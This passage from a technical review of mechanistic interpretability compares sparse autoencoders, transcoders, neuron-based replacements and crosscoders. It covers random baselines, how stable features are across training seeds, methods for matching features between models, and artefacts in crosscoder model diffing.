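Korznikov and colleagues say in their abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability, probing and editing. This is true only if the best baseline is chosen separately for each measure, because no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Because there were only three training runs of each kind, some of the differences that were not significant may also be real.

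A "near random" direction can also change more during training than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, so it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with nearly any direction that training finds useful. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these SAEs have essentially no chance of containing a close copy of a given true direction, but they can contain many rough copies. A stricter limit of 0.95 still permits a cosine of 0.31 with a useful direction. It reduced explained variance to 0.69, probing to 0.64 and editing to 0.68.

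The encoder was free to learn, which helps explain the interpretability result. An interpretability score depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and not on the feature's decoder direction. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. So the scores respond to learning, but they give little information about the decoder directions, which researchers use whenever they steer a model or trace one feature's effect on another.

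The editing test is also flawed because a dictionary that never changes anything scores about 0.5, since it leaves all the other facts intact. One baseline for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The scores on that model are similar mostly because none of the dictionaries edited successfully.

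Even so, the baselines take little compute to train and make published scores much easier to interpret. A probing accuracy of 0.72 is less impressive when fixed random directions reach 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, and they don't claim that the gaps would be similar.

### A language model whose units are known

If a language model is trained with sparse neurons, those neurons can serve as known answers for testing a replacement model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP and a TopK rule that lets only eight of them fire per token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors. The neurons are also interpretable, with one firing on the lesson at the end of a story and another on loud noises. They scored 0.87 in an automated interpretability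 test, compared with 0.61 for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time. They measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest direction in the dictionary, then averaged over all neurons. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. A random dictionary of this size would score about 0.24 if the neurons' output vectors are spread evenly, so both had learned a good deal about those vectors.

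The transcoder had an advantage because it has the same form as the layer it imitates and could in principle copy it exactly. To address this, the team repeated the test with four and sixteen active features and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka training. The transcoder scored higher every time, at 0.56 to 0.72 against 0.37 to 0.47. All of these transcoders still resemble the sparse layer much more than the MLP of an ordinary language model, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary models.

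The MLP's output is a sparse sum of 8,192 vectors, as an SAE assumes, and the SAE could have learned the correct dictionary. It learned a different one instead, with an error of under 4%. The transcoder's error was only 1%, but on average its directions were still well short of matching the true ones.

Compressing a sparse layer can produce dense neurons. In an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons trained to imitate the sparse layer, each neuron combined about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, including unrelated ones. This is expected if superposition explains polysemantic neurons. It doesn't show that ordinary language models learn their neurons this way, since here the sparse layer existed before the dense one.

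### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Neurons in ordinary language models are also better units than their reputation suggests. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski compare these neurons with the features of released transcoders.

The models they studied use gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input:

a = σ(g) × u

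Here g and u are the two sums, and σ is a smoothed version of ReLU. When g is large, σ(g) is close to g, so a is close to g × u. If g and u are both 3, the activation is about 9, and the neuron responds most to a change that raises both sums. If g is 3 and u is −3, the activation is about −9, and it becomes more negative when g rises and u falls. One neuron can therefore detect two different things, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count its positive and negative activations as separate units, each with its own input direction. The 10,240 neurons in one MLP of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units.

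A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. In most of the transcoders, these features form a separate cluster, so a cosine cutoff of 0.6 or 0.7 isn't arbitrary, though the choice of cutoff affects the totals a lot. With a cutoff of 0.7, neuron features account for 14 to 59% of feature activity in the later half of the layers across 13 open transcoders, and for more than half in seven of them. With a cutoff of 0.6, measured two-thirds of the way through each network, the range is 38 to 83%. Their share of activity is much larger than their share of the dictionary (4 to 31% in the later layers with a cutoff of 0.7) because they fire more than ten times as often as other features.

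The features resemble their matching neurons in activations as well as weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski used each neuron's activation to predict when its matching feature would fire, and scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a random case where the feature fires ranks above a random case where it doesn't. The median AUC was 0.977. But the features are more selective, typically firing about a third as often as their neurons.

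Neuron features can also be important to a model's performance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of neuron features involved in addition in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up about 40% or more of the features in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested. They were much less common in early layers, perhaps because the neurons there are more polysemantic.

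### Neurons as a replacement model

Even if so many features are neurons, transcoders have done better than keeping only the most active neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found this for both reconstruction and predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B, where the neurons that were kept had an FVU above 1, which is worse than always guessing the mean.

They then added a correction. For each layer, a single trained matrix W, plus a constant, adjusts the pruned output:

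ŷ = W × (output of the k most active neurons) + constant

With this correction, the neurons' predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's than the transcoders' did, but the neurons' FVU was still substantially higher. The same was true of the other models tested. More elaborate corrections lowered the FVU further but didn't improve the predictions.

The earlier comparison therefore partly measured how badly raw pruning distorts an MLP's output, and a linear map can repair much of that distortion. The new comparison, however, favours neurons, because the loss used to train the correction includes KL divergence itself, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct the MLP's output. A transcoder with the same correction might do as well. Even so, the result establishes that much of the variance that a transcoder captures and pruned neurons miss has little effect on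 the network's predictions.

With 10 to 100 active units per token, attribution graphs built from the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons, but graphs built from TopK transcoders did not.

### What the other features correspond to

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that transcoder features that don't match neurons mostly don't correspond to anything stable in the MLP. Their evidence comes from Jacobians, repeated training and initialisation.

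The Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same figure, and all the other features together reached only about 0.05. This gap may overstate how poor the other features are, because the test suits neurons particularly well. Olah's note on faithfulness implies that a feature spread over many neurons should match the Jacobian less closely even if the feature is real.

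The training test used pairs of TopK transcoders trained on the same layer, with only the random starting values changed. A feature counts as shared if the other transcoder has one with nearly the same encoder and decoder directions.

| Features in each transcoder | Shared between runs | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| about 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
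| about 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary thirty times larger only about doubled the number of shared features, and the largest dictionary had barely more shared features than the layer has signed neurons. Neuron features made up most of the shared features in the smaller dictionaries, but slightly under half in the dictionary with a million features.

The result also depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. Two JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features each shared about 67,000 features, but only 13,000 in each matched neurons, so at least four-fifths of the shared features did not match neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this in an appendix and do not explain it, though it contradicts their abstract, which says that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders also use JumpReLU.

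The initialisation evidence has the same limit. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder directions of features that did not match neurons had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, while the directions of those that did had moved almost completely away. Some of this transcoder's features therefore seem to be random directions that training adjusted just enough to be useful, much like the features of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues held near their starting points. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most live features had moved a long way, whether or not they matched neurons.

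Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized the encoders of TopK transcoders at neuron directions instead of random ones. The share of features whose encoders had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Two dictionaries can therefore fit a layer equally well with very different features. This is a reason not to read much into an individual non-neuron feature, but it also means that the share of neuron features depends partly on the initialization.

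Preliminary results for two cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) show that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. It could equally mean that the CLT is working as intended, since a feature that the network spreads over several layers shouldn't match any one neuron.

### What neurons miss

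Transcoders have a clear advantage on narrow, rare concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 word pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors". A good detector should fire on "social security" but not on either word alone.

Neurons and transcoder features get nearly the same score on the usual probing measure. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.991 with eight neurons and 0.996 with eight transcoder features. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best single unit for each pair and looked at the text that activated it most, the text contained the pair for 75.6% of the features and 0% of the neurons. The neurons carried enough information to tell the classifier's examples apart, even though none of them individually detected the pair.

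The size of the advantage depends on the transcoder. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% with Matryoshka training and 2.6% with ordinary TopK, compared with 0.6% for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such pairs as units or whether the transcoder creates detectors for them because they are common in text.

Neurons are also harder to interpret than transcoder features at moderate activations. In one test, a language model saw example texts for two units and had to decide which unit a further text belonged to. It did about equally well for neurons and transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse for neurons when the texts came from the whole range.

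When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons at layer 22 are active, none of them specific to red. The transcoder has features that each combine two to four neurons and respond to red much more cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as early evidence that transcoders can resolve some real polysemanticity.

### Probes, and the case for discovery

If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a linear probe is a simpler alternative to all of these dictionaries. It learns one set of weights from labelled examples and applies it directly to the raw activation. Peng and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers that used SAE features from Gemma 2 9B did no better than those that used the model's raw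 activations.

Peng and colleagues explain that an SAE's features contain less information than the activation they reconstruct, which is a good reason to expect no advantage when labels are plentiful. Kantamneni and colleagues found no advantage with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data either. An SAE might have helped when labels were few, because a classifier would have much less to learn if the dictionary already contained the right concept.

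Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in eight models, the best single neuron had a higher average AUC on the same 113 tasks than the best transcoder feature. The gap ranged from 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.856 against 0.845) to 0.071 in Gemma 2 2B (0.851 against 0.780).

Another 2025 study, by Wu and colleagues, tested SAEs and other methods on 500 concepts. Four methods detected the concepts better than SAEs did, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. According to Peng and colleagues, these results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority in 2025.

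Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks begin with a known concept, whereas SAEs are most useful when nobody knows what to look for. A probe tests only for a concept chosen in advance, such as sarcasm. An SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without labels, and a researcher can search the list for those that predict some outcome. Movva and colleagues used an SAE this way to find concepts that predict how many people engage with a news headline, or which party a speech in Congress comes from.

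When features are used to suggest hypotheses about data, it hardly matters whether the language model uses them. For example, "headlines that ask a direct question get more clicks" is a claim about headlines, so researchers can test it on new headlines. Even a feature from a partly random dictionary would be useful if it suggested a hypothesis that new data confirmed.

Peng and colleagues' other example is finding out which concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or plans a line of verse. Claims of this kind are about the network, so the doubts raised by the frozen dictionaries and the repeated training runs apply in full, and a feature is only a candidate until an intervention supports it. Candidates can also come from methods other than SAEs and transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B without any dictionary and found a neuron that fires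 on apologies.

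## Matching features between separately trained dictionaries

To test whether two language models represent the same things, researchers often train a dictionary on each and count the features that appear in both. But two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model also differ if training starts from different random values (a different "seed"). If two such dictionaries share 40% of their features, a 35% overlap between dictionaries for two different models is hardly evidence that the models differ. The overlap between seeds is therefore about the most one can expect between models.

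### Pairing the features

Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. When both dictionaries describe the same activations, researchers can compare two features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, usually with a cutoff of 0.7.

A cosine cutoff of 0.7 is far above chance. The closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given direction. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two features the same, because one direction then accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. If feature A matches feature B and B matches feature C at exactly 0.7, A and C can be almost perpendicular.

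The simplest method, best match, pairs each feature in the first dictionary with the most similar feature in the second, even if several features share the same match. One-to-one matching uses each feature only once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

Suppose dictionary A has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while dictionary B has (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). The cosines are:

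| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.96 | 0 | −0.28 |
| A3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With best match, A1 and A2 both match B1, and A3 matches B2, so all of A's features count as shared. One-to-one matching pairs A2 with B1 and A3 with B2, which leaves A1 with B3. Their cosine is 0.60, below the cutoff, so two thirds of the features count as shared. Best match from B to A also gives two thirds, because the closest feature to B3 is A1. Feature splitting can cause such differences, because one dictionary may have two narrow features where the other has one.

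### One network, two seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the features one-to-one twice, first by encoder weights and then by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same counterpart in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

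Across nine SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features are easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't show that a feature will recur in another run. For example, one fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, but its similarity to its assigned counterpart in another run was only 0.10.

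Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much higher than 42%, partly because the test ignores the encoder. The networks, SAE locations and dictionary sizes also differ. No single figure can therefore serve as the ceiling for every comparison, so researchers have to measure the ceiling with the same kind of dictionary and matching rule that the comparison uses.

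The choice between best match and one-to-one matching made little difference in either study. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%. The choice should matter more when the dictionaries differ in size, since one-to-one matching between 16,000 and 64,000 features leaves at least three quarters of the larger dictionary unmatched.

How consistently features reappear across training runs depends heavily on the type of SAE. The table compares four types with similar L0 on the same GPT-2 layer. A feature is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

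| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.) The SAEs in this table that fit better tend to be less stable, but there are exceptions. At the same explained variance of 0.902, 3.8% of a JumpReLU SAE's features were unstable, compared with 11.8% of a TopK SAE's, although the JumpReLU SAE used more active features per token (93 against 80).

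### What the unstable features are

Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, and more often respond to spelling. Automatic explanations mention a "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Removing unstable features also damaged reconstruction and next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency. Counting the features two runs share therefore understates how much the runs agree on what matters to the network's predictions.

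Unstable features don't seem to be pure noise, because although each one rarely recurs, together they span a similar lower-dimensional part of activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations in 32 dimensions, built from 80 features with ordinary directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane equally well, so different runs learn different sets. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of those in GPT-2.

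With longer training, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with randomly initialized weights. Very few features were stable across seeds, yet automatic descriptions of features could still score well. Checking stability across seeds can therefore help identify a meaningless dictionary even when its interpretability scores are high.

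### Making dictionaries agree

Building a dictionary from several runs can make it more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and did about as well on standard benchmarks. But the extra training moved some features towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

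Other methods change how the dictionary is trained. Fel and colleagues (2025) tie the dictionary's directions to typical data points, and Sophie Wang and colleagues (2025) put the features in a fixed order, much as Matryoshka training does. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) uses text generated by the language model instead of web text, on the grounds that some web text is unlike anything the model was trained on. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, this also made features more consistent across seeds.

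Researchers who can't train a dictionary several times may be able to estimate feature stability from one run. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that six statistics from a single TopK SAE, which take little compute, predict well which of its features will recur in other runs.

Anything that restricts the training of two dictionaries in the same way will make them more alike, so agreement between them isn't always a good sign. Using the same seed for both is the extreme case. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. This is more plausible given the earlier finding that many TopK transcoder features stay close to their starting directions.

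### Two models, two activation spaces

Decoder cosines can't be used to match features between models with separate activation spaces. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so the cosine between their decoder vectors is undefined. Even if the sizes were equal, the cosine wouldn't measure similarity, because the coordinates of one model don't correspond to those of the other.

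To match features, researchers run both models on the same text and correlate the features' activations. If one feature fires at 0, 3, 0 and 2 on four tokens and another at 0, 6, 0 and 4, their correlation is 1. This method requires both models to split the text into the same tokens, or some way to align the tokens. It also requires enough text for rare features to fire.

A high correlation shows that two features respond to the same text. To test whether the features are also arranged similarly in both models, researchers use measures that don't depend on either model's coordinates. Both measures below start from a list of paired features and their decoder directions.

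**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** computes the distance between every pair of features within each model, then correlates the two lists of distances, usually by rank. If "king" is closer to "queen" than to "carrot" in one model, the same should be true in the other.

**Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA)** first reduces each set of directions to the dimensions in which they vary most. It then finds a weighted sum of each model's remaining dimensions so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the paired features. It repeats this for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

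SVCCA is much less strict, because it allows one space to be a stretched version of the other. Suppose four features in one model lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and their partners in the other model lie at (3, 0), (0, 1), (−3, 0) and (0, −1). Multiplying the first coordinate by 3 turns the first set into the second, so SVCCA is 1 if it keeps both dimensions. However, the rank correlation between the two models' lists of pairwise distances is 0. For example, the second and fourth features are 2 apart in both models, which ties for the largest distance in the first model but is the smallest in the second.

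Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied both measures to pairs of related models. They paired each feature with the feature in the other model whose activity correlated with it most. They then dropped features that fired mainly on punctuation and similar tokens, pairs whose top five tokens shared no keyword, and pairs that weren't one-to-one. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

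Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. Both scores are well above chance, but the gap between them suggests that the two feature spaces resemble each other mainly after stretching, and much less in the actual distances between features.

The filtering also means that the scores cover only features already known to respond to similar words, so we can't conclude anything from them about the other 80%. Those features may be absent from the other model, or the pairing may have failed. Lan and colleagues used only 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models, so a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would have fired about twice. The score of 0.70 should be compared with the score that two SAEs for the same model would get after the same filtering,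 rather than with 1.

Groups of related features also tended to match. For 126 calendar features in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, SVCCA similarity was 0.65, compared with 0.07 when the pairs were shuffled. For 21 country features in two generations of Gemma, it was 0.39, compared with 0.17 when shuffled, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer, and they left the question of how features change during training for later work.

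### Same concepts, same geometry, same work

The claim that models share features can mean that their features respond to the same concepts, have the same geometry, or play the same role in the network. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

The case for shared concepts is the strongest, and it extends across model families. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to translate the activations of different language models into a common space, and trains a single TopK SAE there on four of the models. On the same input, any two of these models shared about 24 of their 32 active features (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6). The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. One feature responded to nationalities in all the models shown, even though the words differed. However, the adapters may create some of this agreement.

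Features that represent the same concepts in two dictionaries may not have the same geometric relationships to one another. Lan and colleagues found that a set of feature pairs could have an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03.

Two features with the same direction can still have different effects. If they fire at 3 and 1 on the same token, removing the first changes the activation three times as much. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore compares how the output changes when each feature of a matched pair is removed. In the image model DINOv2, more pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6. The paper recommends reporting how many pairs pass alongside how many have a high decoder cosine. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) similarly tests matches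 between layers of one model by substituting one feature for the other and measuring the effect on the loss.

Researchers can also look for features that play the same role in different models without matching them to one another. In their study of "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen searched five sizes of Qwen-3 for features that represent the upcoming noun, such as "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was needed. But multiplying these features by five greatly improved the choice of "an" in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while multiplying random features did not. This is good evidence that features for the same concept have a similar effect in models of different sizes, but it doesn't show that the effect passes through the same intermediate steps.

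### When one dictionary is worse

A poor dictionary can make a model seem to lack features that it has. For example, two models might use the same 100 properties, but the first model's dictionary recovers 90 of them and the second's recovers 50. If the dictionaries recover properties independently of each other, about 45 of the first dictionary's 90 features will have a counterpart in the second. The other half will seem unique to the first model, although both models use them.

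Equal reconstruction quality doesn't rule this out. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features strictly matched those of the reference SAE, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens was only slightly worse at preserving the model's predictions, and the one trained on 50 million was very close to the reference. Accuracy in detecting a concept with one feature also changed little. (Two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens might not match fully either, so 29% should not be judged against 100%.)

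More training data doesn't necessarily make two dictionaries more similar. Ghosh and colleagues prove that their features converge under certain conditions, including that the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its features, and that training gets close to it. The example of artificial features in a shared plane shows how the first condition can fail.

### The fidelity check in the agent-memory study

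*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* is a useful test case because it tried to rule out unequal dictionaries before comparing models. It studies assistants that write facts to a store, manage the store by updating or deleting entries, and read from it to answer questions. For each step, it removed the ten transcoder features that appeared most often across the attribution graphs and measured how much the probability of the model's chosen token changed. It compared that change with the effect of removing random features from the same layers.

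| Qwen-3 model | Write | Manage | Read | Top-token agreement of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 | 98.7% |
| 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 | 97.3% |
| 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 | 97.3% |
| 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 | 98.7% |

The smallest model shows an effect only for managing the store. The transcoders for the 0.6B and 14B models are sparser than the standard ones for the other two. The study takes the 98.7% agreement at 0.6B to rule out poor transcoders.

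How much this proves depends on whether the check included the error terms. The study's description of the check doesn't specify that or whether attention was frozen, though the study's attribution graphs used both error terms and frozen attention. If the check included the error terms, the match would be automatic, with or without frozen attention, and would not be evidence about the transcoders. Freezing attention without including the error terms would make the test easier but wouldn't guarantee a match.

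The errors were probably included. The average KL divergence at 0.6B was 0.0004, so on average at most about 1.4 percentage points of probability moved between tokens. That would be a very small change for replacing 28 MLPs without correcting their errors, given that the best CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model changed the top token on half of a harder set of prompts. The study ran its models in a number format with two or three significant digits, so rounding could account for small differences even with the errors added back. But the prompts leave the model few plausible next tokens, which makes agreement easier, so this is not certain. Either way, the differences between the models are tiny. With 50 prompts for each of three steps, 98.7% is 148 out of 150 and 97.3% is 146.

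The dictionaries also differ in size relative to their models, which a check without the error terms would not address. The dictionaries for all four models have 163,840 features per layer, which is 160 per residual stream dimension in the smallest model and 32 in the largest. If the features at 0.6B are more finely split, removing ten of them removes less of the model's computation. At 8B, removing a hundred features instead of ten raised the Write effect from 0.224 to 0.358. The same test at 0.6B would help show whether the circuit is missing or only spread over more features.

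Other results in the study make bad transcoders a less likely explanation. The 0.6B transcoders were good enough to find the Manage circuit, and a Write circuit was found with the 14B ones, which are also of the sparser variant. Gemma 3, with transcoders from a different team, showed the same order, with a clear effect for Manage at 1B and for all three steps at 4B. But with another memory system, whose Write step produces keywords and tags instead of sentences, the 0.6B model did show a Write effect, so its absence under the first system can't be a fixed property of a model that size.

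## One dictionary trained on two models

When researchers train separate dictionaries on two models and then match their features, they can't easily tell a real difference from a failed match. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by using a single dictionary for both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note, introduced the method. Model diffing means finding out what changed between two models by comparing their internal states. Usually one is a base model, trained only to predict text, and the other is a version of it that was fine-tuned (trained further) to hold conversations or to reason. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features across snapshots of a single model during its initial training.

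### One set of strengths, two decoders

Both models process the same text. For each token, researchers store a pair of activations, hᴬ from model A and hᴮ from model B, usually from a middle layer. The encoder computes one strength for each feature from both activations:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢᴬ · hᴬ + wᵢᴮ · hᴮ + cᵢ)

Each feature then has two directions, one for each model, and two decoders use the same strengths to rebuild the two activations:

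ĥᴬ = bᴬ + f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …

ĥᴮ = bᴮ + f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

The original version adds up the two reconstruction errors and an L1 penalty:

loss = ‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The calculation doesn't compare hᴬ with hᴮ directly, so the models can have different numbers of dimensions. A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in both models if it fires on the same text, even if its directions in the two models are unrelated.

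The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two vectors, whereas the one for cross-layer transcoders uses the length of all the vectors joined into one. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1.0 to model A and one of length 0.05 to model B. Removing the short vector lowers the sum from 1.05 to 1, but it lowers the joined length only from 1.00125 to 1, a reduction forty times smaller. Adding the lengths therefore pushes a feature's vector towards zero in a model to which it writes little. Lindsey and colleagues chose this penalty partly because they wanted features specific to one model.

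### Relative decoder norm

To decide which model a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two vectors. The relative decoder norm for model A is

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

If the lengths are 1.0 in model A and 0.05 in model B, R is 1.0/1.05, or about 0.95, which is usually taken to mean that the feature is exclusive to model A. A value near 0.5 means that the feature is shared, and a value near 0 means that it is exclusive to model B.

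Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand features. Some of the base model's exclusive features represented conversations at odds with how Claude is trained to behave, but most exclusive features were hard to interpret. A few thousand shared features had directions with a very low or negative correlation between the two models, which may mean that the fine-tuned model uses a concept from the base model in a new way.

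Model B may still have the concept when the value is 0.95. If the feature fires at a strength of 60, it adds a vector of length 3 to model B's activation, and a small contribution can have a large effect on the output. The L1 penalty can even shrink model B's vector to zero when both models have the concept.

### Two ways to create a false exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two such artefacts while comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

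The first, complete shrinkage, is the crosscoder's version of the shrinkage in L1-trained SAEs. Suppose a concept adds 3 to the chat model's activation along some direction and 1 to the base model's. With λ = 2, the penalty lowers each contribution by λ/2 = 1, so the feature adds 2 to the chat model's reconstruction and nothing to the base model's. Its relative decoder norm for the chat model is therefore 1, although the true contributions give 0.75. The concept's contribution to the base model becomes part of that model's reconstruction error.

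The second artefact, latent decoupling, splits one concept between two features. Suppose a concept has a strength of 3 in both models. One shared feature with two vectors of length 1 adds an L1 penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) × λ = 6λ. Two features, one writing only to the chat model and the other only to the base model, add 3λ each and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the L1 loss is no lower with the shared feature. If each model also uses the concept in some contexts where the other doesn't, splitting takes two features instead of the three needed for a more informative description, with one for the shared contexts and one for each model's own.

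Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly on different text. In those cases, the models apparently represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. This is a real difference between the models, but it doesn't mean that the chat model learned a new concept.

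BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It has no penalty that pushes a vector's length to zero, and a shared feature counts once toward its limit on active features, while a split pair counts twice.

### Latent scaling

To detect false exclusives, Minder and colleagues test whether a supposedly chat-only feature helps to explain the base model after all. Latent scaling takes what the feature writes to the chat model and finds the multiple β of it that best fits some target y:

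minimise Σ ‖β f(x) dᶜʰᵃᵗ − y(x)‖²

The sum runs over many tokens. The ratio is the β for a target from the base model divided by the β for the matching target from the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both.

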